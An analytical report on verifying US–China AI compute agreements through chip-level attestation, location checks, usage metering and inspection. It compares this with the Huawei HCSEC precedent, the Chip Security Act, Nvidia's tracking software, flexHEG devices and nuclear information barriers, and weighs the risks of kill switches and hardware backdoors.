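The HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 1st Annual Report* concluded in 2015 that the arrangement had sufficiently mitigated the risks to national security, and the board repeated this judgement in 2017. In 2018 it lowered its verdict to "only limited assurance" in its *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre Oversight Board 2017 Annual Report*, which covers 2017–18.

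The 2019 edition, the HCSEC Oversight Board's *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2019* (2019), gives the reasons most clearly. A team of 38 people completed 39 product evaluations in 2018 and reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators. Some were elementary mistakes, and some had persisted from earlier versions. The NCSC did not blame the Chinese state for them, but a spy who knows of an accidental flaw can exploit it as well as a deliberate one.

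A more basic difficulty was that the inspectors could not be sure the source code they read had produced the software running on equipment in British networks. Network equipment runs a *binary*, the machine-readable file that a build process produces from source code. To link the two, HCSEC had to build the software itself and show that the result was equivalent to what Huawei shipped. Huawei's build process was too disorderly for HCSEC to do this at any useful scale.

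Continued inspection brought some progress. In 2020 Huawei supplied eight product builds that the inspectors could link to their source code, and it fixed all the vulnerabilities that HCSEC reported, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. But the board saw no overall improvement in the quality of Huawei's engineering. Ten years of inspection had given Britain detailed knowledge of the equipment's weaknesses, which is useful for managing them, but it could not guarantee that unexamined products were secure.

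American sanctions, not the discovery of a backdoor, prompted the decision to remove Huawei from the new 5G networks. In May 2020 Washington tightened its restrictions on Huawei's chip supply, which meant the company would have to redesign its products. The sanctions also threatened to stop equipment and design information from reaching the inspectors. 5Gradar's *Special Huawei report* quotes the NCSC's conclusion that this prevented "the functioning of the UK’s security mitigation strategy with Huawei". In July the government barred operators from buying new Huawei 5G equipment after the end of 2020 and told them to remove what they had by 2027 (Conradi, Keogh and Santos, 2020).

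HCSEC continued under a new company that was not on the US sanctions list. City AM's *Dorries blamed as Huawei watchdog report goes unpublished for two years* notes that its work continued in Banbury even though the government had published no report since 2021.

### Which conditions would carry over to a treaty

Four conditions recur in these arrangements:

- **Domestic cryptography.** The buyer's own algorithms protect its data, as in the TCM, Jintide and the special edition of Windows.
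- **A domestic monitor.** A device that the buyer trusts watches the foreign component, as in Jintide.
- **Local control of updates.** The foreign vendor cannot change the product without going through a local body, as with CMIT.
- **Access to source code.** The buyer's experts can read what the vendor wrote, as at HCSEC. Microsoft has also offered Chinese officials access to Windows source code, under an agreement first signed in 2003.

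All four arrangements were designed to satisfy the buyer. Chinese officials could remove whatever they disliked from Windows because nobody in Washington relied on what those computers reported. But a treaty monitor has to send information that a rival state will believe. The vendors were also protecting their sales, and that motive may not persuade the US government to let Chinese inspectors examine American technology.

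Of the conditions set in these earlier cases, the use of domestic cryptography is the easiest to apply to AI verification. An accelerator could sign each report with both an American algorithm and China's SM2, and the verifier could reject any report that lacked either signature. The commitment to a model could likewise combine an American hash with one from China's SM3, so a substitute file would have to match both. This would protect each side against a hidden weakness in the other's algorithms. It would not protect Beijing against Nvidia if Nvidia generated and kept both signing keys.

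A monitor like Jintide would be hard to use on AI accelerators, for both technical and political reasons. Jintide traces memory through modified memory modules, but an H100's memory sits inside the same package as the processor, where nobody could add a tracing device without Nvidia's help. If a Chinese chip could read an accelerator's memory and hold the accelerator in reset, Washington would also see it as a tool for falsifying the evidence. A monitor at the edge of the data centre would be easier to accept. It could block outgoing messages that did not have the agreed form, but it could not alter a signed report without invalidating the signature. In American data centres, Beijing would want a Chinese device, which Washington would suspect was being used for spying. This conflict may ease if each side makes its own devices.

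Washington and Beijing would both have to approve each firmware version. If Beijing alone decided which version ran in Chinese data centres, it could keep an old one with flaws that let it forge reports. Beijing would again have to trust a US company's updates if Nvidia made the decision alone. But joint approval would let either government block urgent repairs. The hundreds of problems found in Huawei's equipment suggest that such repairs would be frequent, so the agreement would need a deadline for approving them and a rule for what happens when one side refuses.

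Chinese inspectors could also be given access to source code, as HCSEC was, provided that they can match the code to what the chips run. Negotiators would do well to settle how to do this before the first inspection, since HCSEC was still working on it after a decade. The inspections would also need an exemption from export controls, because Washington could otherwise halt them, much as its sanctions disrupted the inspection of Huawei's equipment. Washington would have reason to hesitate to allow inspections, because a Chinese team that found a flaw in Nvidia's firmware could keep quiet and exploit it in American data centres that run on the same chips. Huawei ran a similar risk by showing its code to people cleared by British intelligence, but it stood to gain sales in Britain.

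None of these arrangements had to include a right to leave, because the buyer could already stop using the technology without anyone's consent. Beijing could uninstall Windows when it wanted, and Britain could give its operators several years to replace Huawei's equipment. But a state that removed a treaty monitor would alarm its rival at once and might be suspected of preparing to cheat. Beijing's earlier acceptances are therefore weaker precedents than they seem. A treaty could restore some of the freedom to stop using a device by approving it for a fixed term and stating in advance what would replace it if either side withdrew its approval.

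## Separating verification from the power to switch chips off

Microsoft's Chinese partner kept Windows activation inside China, which removed one way for an American company to stop Chinese officials' computers from abroad. Some designs for verifying AI agreements would build a similar power into accelerators, while others would only have the chip report on itself. Beijing has much less reason to refuse a chip that only reports, provided that nobody can later modify it to accept remote shutdown commands.

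### Five functions a chip could have

Politicians and journalists often lump five functions together as "tracking" or "chip security". The functions differ in what leaves the chip, what enters it, and what happens when the owner disconnects it from the outside world.

| Function | What leaves the chip | What enters it | When contact is lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity attestation | Signed statement of its identity and firmware | A random number | Chip keeps working; its firmware is unconfirmed |
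| Location verification | Signed reply to a timed query | A random number from a known server | Chip keeps working; its location is unconfirmed |
| Usage metering | Signed totals of work done, or only "below the limit" | A request for the record | Chip keeps working; records wait on the device |
| Expiring licence | Request for renewal | Signed permit with an end date | Chip stops or slows when the permit runs out |
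| Remote shutdown | Nothing, or a confirmation | Signed order to stop | Chip keeps working; the order cannot reach it |

In attestation, the chip includes the verifier's random number in its signed statement, so the prover can't replay an old statement. The number is harmless data, although a flaw in the code that reads it could give an attacker a way in.

Location verification also measures how long a chip takes to reply to a server. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 km per millisecond, so if the reply arrives *t* milliseconds after the server sends its request, the chip is at most 100 × *t* km away. An owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The chip has to sign the reply with its own key, because otherwise a different machine near the server could reply in its place.

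Usage metering could reveal the most, but it doesn't have to. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes signed receipts that pass from chip to chip along with the results of the work. Three chips might record that they contributed *X*, *Y* and *Z* operations to one model. Together they could then release only a statement that the total was below an agreed limit.

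Isolating a data centre from outside networks, the usual precaution for sensitive work, protects its owner against remote shutdown but not against an expiring licence. Chips that receive no renewal stop working when their licence runs out. The issuer's power depends on how long licences last. If they last 90 days and their end dates are spread evenly, an issuer that stops renewing them will halt a third of the chips within 30 days and all of them within 90. Shorter licences would stop a cheating state sooner, but also an honest state whose rival had started a dispute.

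### How a reporting feature could become a disabling one

Suppose version 1 of a chip's firmware signs a daily usage report and does nothing else. Nvidia then writes version 2, which stops the chip if 30 days pass without a signed acknowledgement from the verifier. Version 2 has a valid signature, so the root of trust accepts it as it did version 1. The update has turned the reporting feature into an expiring licence without any change to the hardware.

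Beijing could refuse to install version 2, but a treaty might make that difficult. The verifier will want known flaws fixed because the prover could use them to forge reports, so it may accept reports only from the latest version. Beijing would then have to either fall out of compliance or give its rival the power to switch off its chips.

Even without issuing new firmware, a vendor could make chips fail verification. If it supplies the reference values that the verifier checks each report against, it can withdraw the values for the firmware version in use, and every report will fail. The chips will still compute, but if the agreement permits only chips that pass, the owner will have to turn them off.

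Four tests follow for any proposed device:

1. Who holds the signing keys?
2. Does the device accept commands, or only answer questions?
3. Does the chip keep working when a check fails?
4. Can anyone change the device's function after installation?

Engineers can test on the day of delivery whether a device takes commands and whether the chip survives a failed check. The answers about keys and later changes show whether those findings will still hold a year later. None of the tests would expose a function that the vendor had hidden from the start.

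### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, the American bill that the CAC cited when it summoned Nvidia, is meant to catch smugglers rather than verify treaties, but it is the nearest thing to an official American design for chips that report back. The May 2025 draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *Chip Security Act*, 2025) would have required location verification on every covered chip within 180 days.

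Lawmakers have since rewritten the bill to give the Commerce Department more time and more choice. A House committee approved a new version by 42 votes to 0 in March 2026, according to FastDemocracy's *Chip Security Act* (2025). In June, the bill's Republican sponsor offered a detailed text, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), which would give the department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced data-centre chips sent abroad. The mechanism could be periodic on-site audits, statements from a US-based company that it still controls the chips, timed queries from a trusted server, or other methods the department finds reliable.

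The Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act by November, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). On 3 December the last senator whose consent was needed agreed to include it in the final package, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Her unnamed sources said the bill had changed little, but Congress had not yet released the final wording or voted on it.

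Huizenga's text of the Act does fairly well on commands and on failed checks. An audit sends nothing into the chip, and a timed query only requests a reply. The text doesn't require the chip to stop if a check fails. The worst immediate consequence it specifies is a report to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office.

It does worse on keys and later changes. The vendor would still be the only party signing firmware. Within two years of enactment, and then every year for three years, the department would have to consider "enhancements", including ways to prevent unauthorised use of the chips. It could require these for any chip that is exported or changes hands abroad. The new requirement would not apply to a chip that stayed where it was, but a Chinese buyer could not know in advance which features the next shipment would include.

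Supporters and critics disagree most about kill switches. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, claims that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. The clause in Huizenga's text is weaker. It provides that nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a kill switch, so the commerce secretary has no duty to impose one, but the clause does not ban it. Another clause preserves the department's enforcement powers under other laws. Still, a text about detecting diverted chips would be a weak basis for claiming authority to require a kill switch, so supporters are right about the bill's aim but overstate its wording.

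The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that timed queries would locate a chip only to within about 50 miles, require only a software update, and leave the chip running even if someone moved it. It says the owner would control the software, but this fits poorly with Huizenga's text, which counts trying to disable the mechanism as tampering that exporters may have to report. If owners get into trouble for switching the software off, they don't have the kind of control that matters to Beijing.

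Eastland notes that Nvidia and other companies called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. Trade associations objected that many data centres have no outside connection, but the option of on-site audits largely answers this. Nvidia's August 2025 essay *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which doesn't name the Act, compared built-in controls with the Clipper Chip, an American encryption device of the 1990s with built-in government access. Researchers found flaws in that device that outsiders could exploit, and distrust of the government's access also undermined confidence in it. The bill's supporters reply that location software could not read anyone's data. This is a fair answer about the software as they describe it, but it doesn't address what a later version might do.

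Beijing would have other reasons to dislike the Act as a model for a treaty. It exempts chips inside the United States, it lets Washington set different requirements for different countries and companies, and one of its main purposes is to catch chips on their way to China. Any changes Washington might offer would be a matter for negotiation.

### Nvidia's optional software, and how it became compulsory

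Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software easily passes two of the tests. According to Nvidia, the program that customers install is read-only and open source, and they can check what it collects by reading the code or saving sample output. The program can't change the chip's settings, and the chip keeps running if the program stops reporting.

A state that distrusts Nvidia gains little from reading the open-source program, because Nvidia still controls the keys and its service determines whether a chip's signed report passes. This integrity check also works only on the Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations. The software can monitor the H20 and H200, which belong to the older Hopper generation, but it cannot run the check on them.

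The history of the software suggests a weakness in the fourth test. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as an "opt-in" service. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to enrol to become official Nvidia partners, which brings preferred access to scarce chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The wider requirement for AI cloud companies outside the United States followed at the end of that month. By then, software introduced to help run data centres had become a tool for export inspections.

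Nvidia did this by changing its terms for customers and didn't need to give the software a new power. Customers who want the next shipment have little choice but to accept. Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what the penalty for refusal is, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. An agreement would therefore have to specify both what a feature does and who may make it compulsory.

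### A device that can refuse forbidden work

Petrie and colleagues propose a much more extensive design called *flexible hardware-enabled guarantees* (flexHEG). They would seal each accelerator and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything going to or from the accelerator would pass through this processor, which could sign statements about the work. If its owner or a group of states configured it to, the processor could also block work that broke a rule, for example by stopping a training run at an agreed number of operations. The whole design would be open to inspection.

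If someone opened the enclosure, the device would wipe its secret keys and could also destroy the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers evidently take the fear of remote disablement seriously, because they keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it from a distance.

FlexHEG is a family of devices, and the results of the tests depend on the configuration. The owner alone could hold the power to sign rules, or a large group of states could share it. In the version that enforces rules, the processor could require a firmware update every three months and block the accelerator if none arrived, which amounts to an expiring licence. Whoever controls updates could shorten the interval to one week. A location rule could likewise stop any chip that failed to prove it was near an approved server. Because this version accepts commands,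 stops after a failed check and can change its function after installation, Beijing's only protection would be a share in the signing keys.

David Dalrymple, who conceived the idea, wanted permanent limits on what later rules could require, so that no update could force a chip to report to the authorities. Petrie and colleagues, including Dalrymple, conclude that early versions probably can't achieve this. Engineers would need a bottom layer of firmware that nobody could alter, so they would have to get it right the first time. They would also have to define terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" precisely enough for a machine to recognise them, yet loosely enough to permit useful updates. Petrie and colleagues therefore lean towards devices that carry out verification but do not force updates.

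### Whether detection would come too late

The main argument for building enforcement into the chip is that a report of a violation only helps if someone can act on it in time. Terrorists may not care about punishment, and a powerful state may be able to withstand it. If a forbidden training run gives the violator a decisive advantage, its rivals may learn of the violation too late to do anything about it.

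A simple calculation shows when this matters. Let keeping the agreement be worth 1 to a state. Let *w* be the chance that it wins the race if it cheats, *g* the value of winning, and *c* the chance that the race ends in catastrophe. If both defeat and catastrophe are worth nothing, cheating pays on average when

*(1 − c) × w × g > 1*.

With a 10% chance of catastrophe and a victory worth 1.5 times the agreement, cheating is the better choice once *w* exceeds about 74%. Petrie and colleagues report almost the same threshold, 75%, from their own game-theoretic model. The numbers are guesses, but *w* depends heavily on how long a violation stays hidden. If prompt detection holds *w* to 50%, cheating is worth only 0.68 times as much as the agreement, and the state should keep the agreement. If slow detection lets *w* rise to 90%, cheating is worth 1.2 times as much. Enforcement on the chip would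 keep *w* low even if no one was monitoring.

The reply is that the power to block forbidden work makes the device unacceptable to Beijing. Beijing's worst case is that Washington stops Chinese computing in a crisis, and an enforcement feature would give Washington a tool for doing so. In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, Aarne and Petrie (2025) warn that even if both sides approved a device, a deliberate flaw in its licence mechanism might let one bloc restrict the other's chips. Petrie and colleagues concede that governments could see binding rules as a violation of sovereignty. They argue that a device that only verifies gives states no new coercive power, but this holds only while nobody can repurpose it.

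Enforcement would also be least effective against the states that most need to be bound. A country that can make its own accelerators can leave the agreement gradually by producing chips without the device, as Petrie and colleagues acknowledge. China already makes accelerators, though they are weaker than Nvidia's. Blocking would work better against terrorists and smaller states than against the two governments negotiating the deal. For an agreement between Washington and Beijing, giving up enforcement seems a reasonable concession to gain Chinese consent, as long as the reports arrive quickly.

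One compromise, which Petrie and colleagues call a *binding commitment*, keeps some of the benefit. The owner places a rule on its own chips that it cannot remove for a fixed period, and others can verify that the rule is in force. Beijing could lock a training cap onto its accelerators for six months without giving Washington a key. But it could not lift the cap in an emergency, and a badly written rule might block legitimate work for the full six months. The commitment would also be worthless to Washington if anyone could replace the firmware before the period ended.

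### Frozen firmware

The simplest way to keep a reporting feature from changing is to forbid all updates. Engineers could burn the hash of one approved firmware version into a chip's fuses and build the chip to reject every other version, even one with a valid signature. Inspectors could test this by trying to load a newer, correctly signed version onto a random sample of chips. Asking Nvidia to destroy its signing key would be less convincing, because nobody can prove that no copy survives.

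Freezing a chip's firmware makes its security flaws permanent, and Britain's experience with Huawei gives little reason to expect accelerator firmware to be free of them. One serious flaw could let the prover forge reports or let a thief steal model weights until the owner replaced the hardware. Replacing 100,000 H100s would cost $3 billion at the $30,000 per chip that Baker and colleagues assume.

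Freezing only the small part that produces reports would leave fewer flaws to worry about and let Nvidia keep improving the rest. But the firmware that manages an accelerator's power and clock can always stop it, so a partial freeze would keep the reports trustworthy but wouldn't prevent a shutdown. To guard against both false reports and shutdowns, the parties would have to freeze nearly everything, or control every update to whatever they left unfrozen.

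### Keys split between both states

If the signing keys were split, the chip would accept only firmware that both governments had approved, so neither could turn a reporting feature into a disabling one on its own. Current chips accept firmware with Nvidia's signature alone, so the parties would have to replace the trusted key in existing chips or design new chips.

A different voting rule could weaken the veto over repairs that joint approval gives each government. If an update needs *k* signatures out of *n*, then *k* governments can impose it and *n − k + 1* can block it, so lowering *k* makes an update harder to block but easier to impose. If a third country held a key and any two signatures sufficed, no single government could block a repair, but Washington and the third country could impose firmware that Beijing opposed.

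A veto over updates is tolerable if it can only delay a repair, but dangerous if chips need updates to keep working. If chips stopped after three months without an update, and both governments had to sign every update, either government could halt all the chips by not signing. If both countries used the same firmware, it would halt its own chips too. That is some deterrent, but a government with plenty of other chips might accept the loss. A split-key agreement should therefore never make a chip's operation depend on the next update.

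The same problem affects a design that Aarne and Petrie consider for blocs that distrust each other. Every output would pass through two security processors, one made by each bloc, and the device would lock down if the two disagreed. This would prevent either bloc from forging a report alone, but it would also let either bloc stop the device by making its own processor disagree. A safer version would mark the report as disputed and let the accelerator keep running. Aarne and Petrie suggest, as an illustration, that a second processor might raise the cost of security from 5% to 10% of the chip's cost.

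### Chips that keep running when a check fails

Designing chips to keep working after a failed check would do the most to reduce the fear of shutdown, and it would also limit the disruption from ordinary faults. Suppose a data centre has 100,000 accelerators, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance of failing its daily check for an innocent reason, such as a broken cable. About 100 checks would fail every day. If each failure stopped a chip, the treaty would cause constant disruption even if both sides were honest.

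Inspectors from the owner's side could test the promise fairly directly by disconnecting a sample of chips for longer than any plausible deadline, moving the chips' clocks forward, sending them invalid replies and checking whether they still did useful work. The inspectors would need to repeat the test after every update.

Most of the disadvantages would fall on Washington, because it would receive a warning instead of a guarantee that the work had stopped. It would also have to work out why a Chinese data centre had stopped reporting. The cause might be a network fault or a forbidden run, and the chips would behave the same way in both cases.

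Limiting how long reports can stop would reduce this risk. At the speed assumed earlier, 100,000 accelerators need about 29 days for a training run of 10²⁶ operations, so a week without reports would allow roughly a quarter of such a run. The agreement could let inspectors visit after a few days without reports. It could also cap the total time without reports over a year, since a cheating state could otherwise spread its run over several claimed breakdowns. Smaller forbidden runs could finish within a few days, so the parties would have to either set tighter reporting deadlines or accept that some violations would be complete before inspectors arrived.

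## Whether a chip can be shown to hide nothing

Testers can find an expiring licence by disconnecting a chip from the network and moving its clock forward, but this won't reveal an undeclared function that waits for a secret signal. If that signal is a 128-bit number, it has about 3 × 10³⁸ possible values, and a laboratory testing a trillion a second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all. Beijing would therefore need other grounds for trusting a chip. Engineers have proposed publishing its design, watching the factory make it, cutting samples open, or using a processor so old or simple that it leaves little room to hide anything.

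### Where a hidden function could enter

Engineers first describe a chip's behaviour in a specialised programming language. Software converts this description into a list of connected logic gates and then into a layout, the drawing that the factory reproduces in silicon. A hostile agency could add something to the original description, to a block of circuitry licensed from another company, or to the silicon during manufacture. It could also substitute a different piece of silicon when the factory packages the chip. NIST, the US standards agency, reports in *Analyzing Collusion Threats in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (2025) that the risk of a hidden alteration is more common in early design and manufacturing. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues point out in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) that no later update can remove such an alteration.

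Whether Beijing could detect an altered chip depends partly on who altered it. If an intelligence agency tampered with chips at the factory, they would differ from Nvidia's design, and comparing them with the design could expose the tampering. If Nvidia had agreed to add a backdoor, it would be part of the design, and every chip would match. Baker and colleagues therefore say a verifier must check separately that the silicon matches the declared layout, that the layout corresponds to the declared circuit, and that the circuit contains no backdoor.

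These checks matter most when an untrusted supplier made the chip and the prover operates it, as with an Nvidia chip that reports to Beijing from an American data centre.

A maker could also hide extra speed. If each accelerator ran at twice its declared speed, a verifier relying on the declaration would miss half the computation. Baker and colleagues suggest comparing new chips with familiar ones for a rough estimate of their speed, or scanning the circuits and separately measuring the clock speed for a precise one.

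### What a published design can prove

Publishing a design lets experts from both countries look for backdoors in it. OpenTitan and Caliptra are open designs for a chip's root of trust. The engineers behind seL4, the core of an operating system, proved mathematically that its code does what its specification says. Aarne and Petrie expect patient, open review to produce more secure chips than commercial development, in which companies rush to release products before their rivals.

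Proving that a chip design hides nothing is practical only for small designs, and the proof doesn't cover the manufactured chip. Baker and colleagues warn that an open root of trust, whose design is published, could be a decoy that is present on the chip but doesn't control it.

Published designs can also remain under suspicion for years. Aarne and Petrie recall speculation that the NSA deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Cryptographers showed in 2007 that whoever chose the constants in Dual_EC_DRBG could have kept secret information that let them predict its output, but the standards agency didn't withdraw it until 2014. Some of the NSA's unexplained changes to DES turned out to protect it against an attack that academics had not yet discovered. In both cases, outsiders could see the odd choices but didn't know the reasons for them. Aarne and Petrie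 would require designers to justify every choice, and they accept that the most suspicious states may insist on a design that both sides draw up from scratch.

The two governments could plausibly do this for a small security chip. But Washington restricts sales of Nvidia's best chips to China, and publishing the full design of an accelerator would defeat that policy by helping Chinese companies build their own. Baker and colleagues note reports that thieves have already taken much of the leading chip designs. Disclosure would therefore reveal less that is new, but Washington is unlikely to treat past theft as a reason to hand over the rest. It might disclose only the part of the chip that signs reports. That could help Beijing trust the reports, but it wouldn't rule out a hidden shutdown function elsewhere on the chip.

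### Watching the factory

A factory could build something other than the agreed design. Aarne and Petrie describe a supervised production line that would make this difficult. The machines would need authorisation from an international body before they could produce any other design. Each bloc would have an observer on site, video would monitor the line continuously, and an organisation other than the manufacturer would test every security chip. Supervisors would assign chips to testing laboratories and finished devices to customers at random, so that a saboteur who altered one batch could not direct it to a complicit tester or a chosen victim.

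Aarne and Petrie think a saboteur would find it extremely difficult to defeat all these layers, even to alter a small number of chips. That seems right for an agency acting without the manufacturer's knowledge. It is less certain when the manufacturer and the host government cooperate, since they would control the building, the staff and the machines' software. An observer can see which machine a wafer enters, but not what the machine does to it at the nanometre scale.

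Politics is also an obstacle, because TSMC makes Nvidia's leading accelerators largely in Taiwan, which Beijing claims as its territory. Taipei and Washington would hesitate to admit Chinese government observers to those factories, where the observers could also learn how the most advanced production works. Older production lines, which many countries have, could make a simple monitoring chip, so the parties could choose a site that neither finds threatening. But supervising any factory comes too late for accelerators already in use.

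### Cutting samples open

Destroying a few existing chips can provide evidence about the rest. Technicians remove a chip's package, strip the silicon one layer at a time, scan each layer with an electron microscope and reconstruct the circuit. The industry already does this to find faults and settle patent disputes, but not routinely. *Out-of-Band Power Side-Channel Detection for Semiconductor Supply Chain Integrity at Scale* (2026) says companies reserve some of the strongest methods for small samples and suspicious lots because they destroy the part. The chips that stay in service are therefore never the ones that were opened, and faster tests offer little protection against a change that leaves normal behaviour intact.

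Suppose a fraction *f* of the chips is altered, and an inspection recognises an altered chip with probability *d*. Each random inspection then finds an alteration with probability *f × d*, and *n* inspections find at least one with probability

*1 − (1 − f × d)^n*.

If 1% of the chips are altered and inspection always detects an alteration, inspecting about 300 chips gives a 95% chance of finding at least one altered chip. If inspection detects only one in ten altered chips, the same chance requires inspecting about 3,000. If it can't detect them at all, no number of inspections is enough. At $30,000 per H100, the chips would cost $9 million for the first sample and $90 million for the second, excluding laboratory work.

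The value of *d* depends partly on how much of each chip the laboratory examines. A modern chip can have up to 100 layers, and stripping them one after another is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest speeding this up by stripping each of 100 copies to a different layer and scanning them all at once. But if an alteration occupies a single layer and only one layer of each chip is scanned, *d* falls to 1/100. Reaching 95% confidence would then take about 30,000 chips, worth $900 million. Scanning only the security module would be much cheaper but would leave most of the chip unexamined.

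The formula also assumes that each miss is independent. This is reasonable when inspectors examine a random part of each chip, but not when their method cannot detect a particular kind of alteration. *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working draft by Cankaya from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in the United States, cites an experiment that changed the chemistry of the silicon without adding a gate or changing the layout. Even an electron microscope would struggle to reveal the change. Baker and colleagues point to other work suggesting that careful stripping can expose some subtle alterations, so *d* is not zero for all of them. But if Beijing believes there is a 20% chance that Washington has an alteration Chinese laboratories cannot detect, it can put its chance of catching Washington at no more than 80%, however many chips it opens.

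The two governments would also have to agree on how to choose the sample. Each could commit to a secret number, then both would reveal their numbers and use the total to select serial numbers, so that neither could steer the choice. They would need to take the sample before the chips were used, because no government would let a rival's laboratory remove an accelerator that had processed its secret models. Seals and later checks would have to ensure that nobody swapped the remaining chips.

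### Mass shutdown and targeted spying

Random inspection is better suited to finding a shutdown function than to finding a few spying devices, because an attacker has to alter many chips to stop a data centre. If only a handful fail, the operator can replace them and restart the work. Suppose the factory added a hidden shutdown function to half the chips in a data centre of 100,000. If inspectors could always recognise an altered chip, checking five chips at random would give them a 97% chance of finding at least one. Even if they recognised only one in ten of the altered chips they examined, checking about 60 chips would give them a 95% chance.

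Spying may require altering far fewer chips. Aarne and Petrie note that an attacker might need to compromise only one device to steal a powerful model. If ten of the data centre's 100,000 chips are altered, 300 perfect inspections have only a 3% chance of finding one. For a 95% chance, inspectors would have to destroy about 26,000. Aarne and Petrie give the example of testing one finished device in every thousand. That would have a 63% chance of including at least one device from an altered batch of 1,000, but only about a 1% chance if the batch contained ten.

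Forged compliance reports resemble the shutdown case when the hidden work is large, because concealing a training run of 10²⁶ operations would require false reports from many accelerators. If those reports depended on altered silicon, inspectors would have a good chance of finding it in a modest sample of chips. But faulty or malicious firmware could produce the same false reports on unaltered chips, so inspectors would have to check the firmware as well.

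If the shutdown function is part of Nvidia's design, comparing chips with the declared circuit won't reveal it, because every chip will match. Inspectors would have to work out what the circuits are for, which is hard because an H100 has 80 billion transistors. But if all the chips are the same, inspectors can spend years studying a few copies. Chinese laboratories could study the H20 in this way without anyone's consent. Beijing has published no discovery of a backdoor, although one would have greatly strengthened its case in 2025. This is weak evidence that the H20 has no backdoor, since the laboratories may have missed something or kept it secret.

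### Nuclear information barriers and a processor from 1975

Nuclear arms controllers faced a similar problem in the 1990s. An inspector wants to confirm that an object awaiting dismantlement is a real warhead, but detailed measurements of its radiation would reveal how it was built. An *information barrier* takes the measurement, compares it with an agreed standard and shows only a green or red light. The host fears that the device will leak the measurement, and the inspector fears that the host has rigged the light.

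Researchers have tried to reassure both sides by building several identical copies of the measuring device. The inspector chooses at random which copy to use and which to take home for examination, and the copy that measured the warhead stays with the host. This is the sampling method again, and it has the same weakness, since examining a copy helps only if the laboratory can recognise an alteration.

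Cankaya reports that after three decades, researchers have failed to build mutually trusted electronics more complex than extremely minimal purpose-built chips, and quotes a review that found "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities" in an electronic system. Warhead verification is an imperfect comparison for AI. A government might guard a warhead design for longer than an algorithm that will soon be out of date, but an AI accelerator is far more complicated than a radiation detector.

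Other nuclear history is more encouraging, because states verified large cuts in missiles mainly by counting and inspecting them, without first proving that a computer was trustworthy. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which released the report by Harack and colleagues, argues that some possible AI agreements are about as verifiable as their historical counterparts. This is a good reason to think inspectors could count accelerators, but a device that reads secrets and reports only a verdict is closer to an information barrier than to a missile count.

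At Princeton University, Moritz Kütt and Alexander Glaser built an information barrier around the 6502, a processor that appeared in 1975 and was later used in the Apple II home computer. When the original chips were made, nobody could have known that they would be used to inspect warheads, so nobody had a reason to rig them for it. The 6502 also has only about 3,500 transistors, which are large enough for an expert to examine under an ordinary microscope. A state could still substitute a doctored replica, and the detector and memory need checking too, but there is far less to examine than in modern electronics.

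Such a processor is far too slow to monitor an AI data centre. It runs at about a million cycles a second, while Baker and colleagues put the traffic on a link between servers at around 100 gigabytes a second. Even if the 6502 could process one byte per cycle, which it can't, it would need more than a day to process one second of that traffic. It could do a much smaller job at the end of the process, such as comparing two 32-byte fingerprints and lighting a green lamp if they match. A faster machine would still have to be trusted to compute the fingerprints.

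Reprogrammable chips offer a faster version of the same protection. The user of a *field-programmable gate array* chooses its circuit after the chip is made, so a saboteur at the factory cannot tailor an alteration to that circuit. Cankaya and colleagues note that military networks and high-speed traders already use such chips. A saboteur who doesn't know the final circuit should find it hard to plant a function that forges a particular treaty report. The chips are less protected against a crude function that stops the whole chip.

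### Whether to keep trying

These methods leave different gaps, so it is natural to combine them. *Verifiable Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ilhan, Withers and colleagues, 2026) surveys the threats from design to manufacture and the available defences, and finds that no single technique gives sufficient protection. It proposes using several layers of defence, concentrating the strictest checks on the chips where an attack would do most harm, and giving neutral third parties a role in verification.

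Layering checks can greatly reduce the chance of missing an alteration. If three independent checks would each miss it 30% of the time, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time. But a capable state would look for an alteration that all three miss for the same reason. Cankaya and colleagues cite the survey as showing that no single technique gives enough assurance against a highly capable adversary, so they designed a monitor that needs no processor trusted by both sides.

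Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about mutual trust. Their scheme includes a data centre whose hardware and code both sides have verified, which would be much easier to build, guard and inspect than every accelerator in both countries. Aarne and Petrie also expect states to begin with a "better-than-nothing" standard based on existing technology and improve it over time. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to overcome the obstacles, but they list matching a scanned chip to its design among the unsolved problems. They also found that researchers had barely worked on most of these problems by early 2025. Grants in 2024 for flexHEG, the sealed monitoring device, came to $4.1 million, a tiny fraction of the cost of developing a leading chip. The lack of a solution so far is therefore weaker evidence that the problem can't be solved than the long nuclear effort might suggest.

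Cankaya advises researchers to "strongly" de-prioritise work on accelerators and general-purpose processors that two rival states could both trust. Under Cankaya's rules, a state should distrust any information-processing chip that it did not make at home, even after inspecting it. Cankaya also wants a system that governments could install within weeks or months, but hardening the supply chain of a complex component takes years even when only one state has to trust it. Even a trustworthy processor would not be enough, because the part that turns light from an optical fibre into bits contains its own sophisticated processor.

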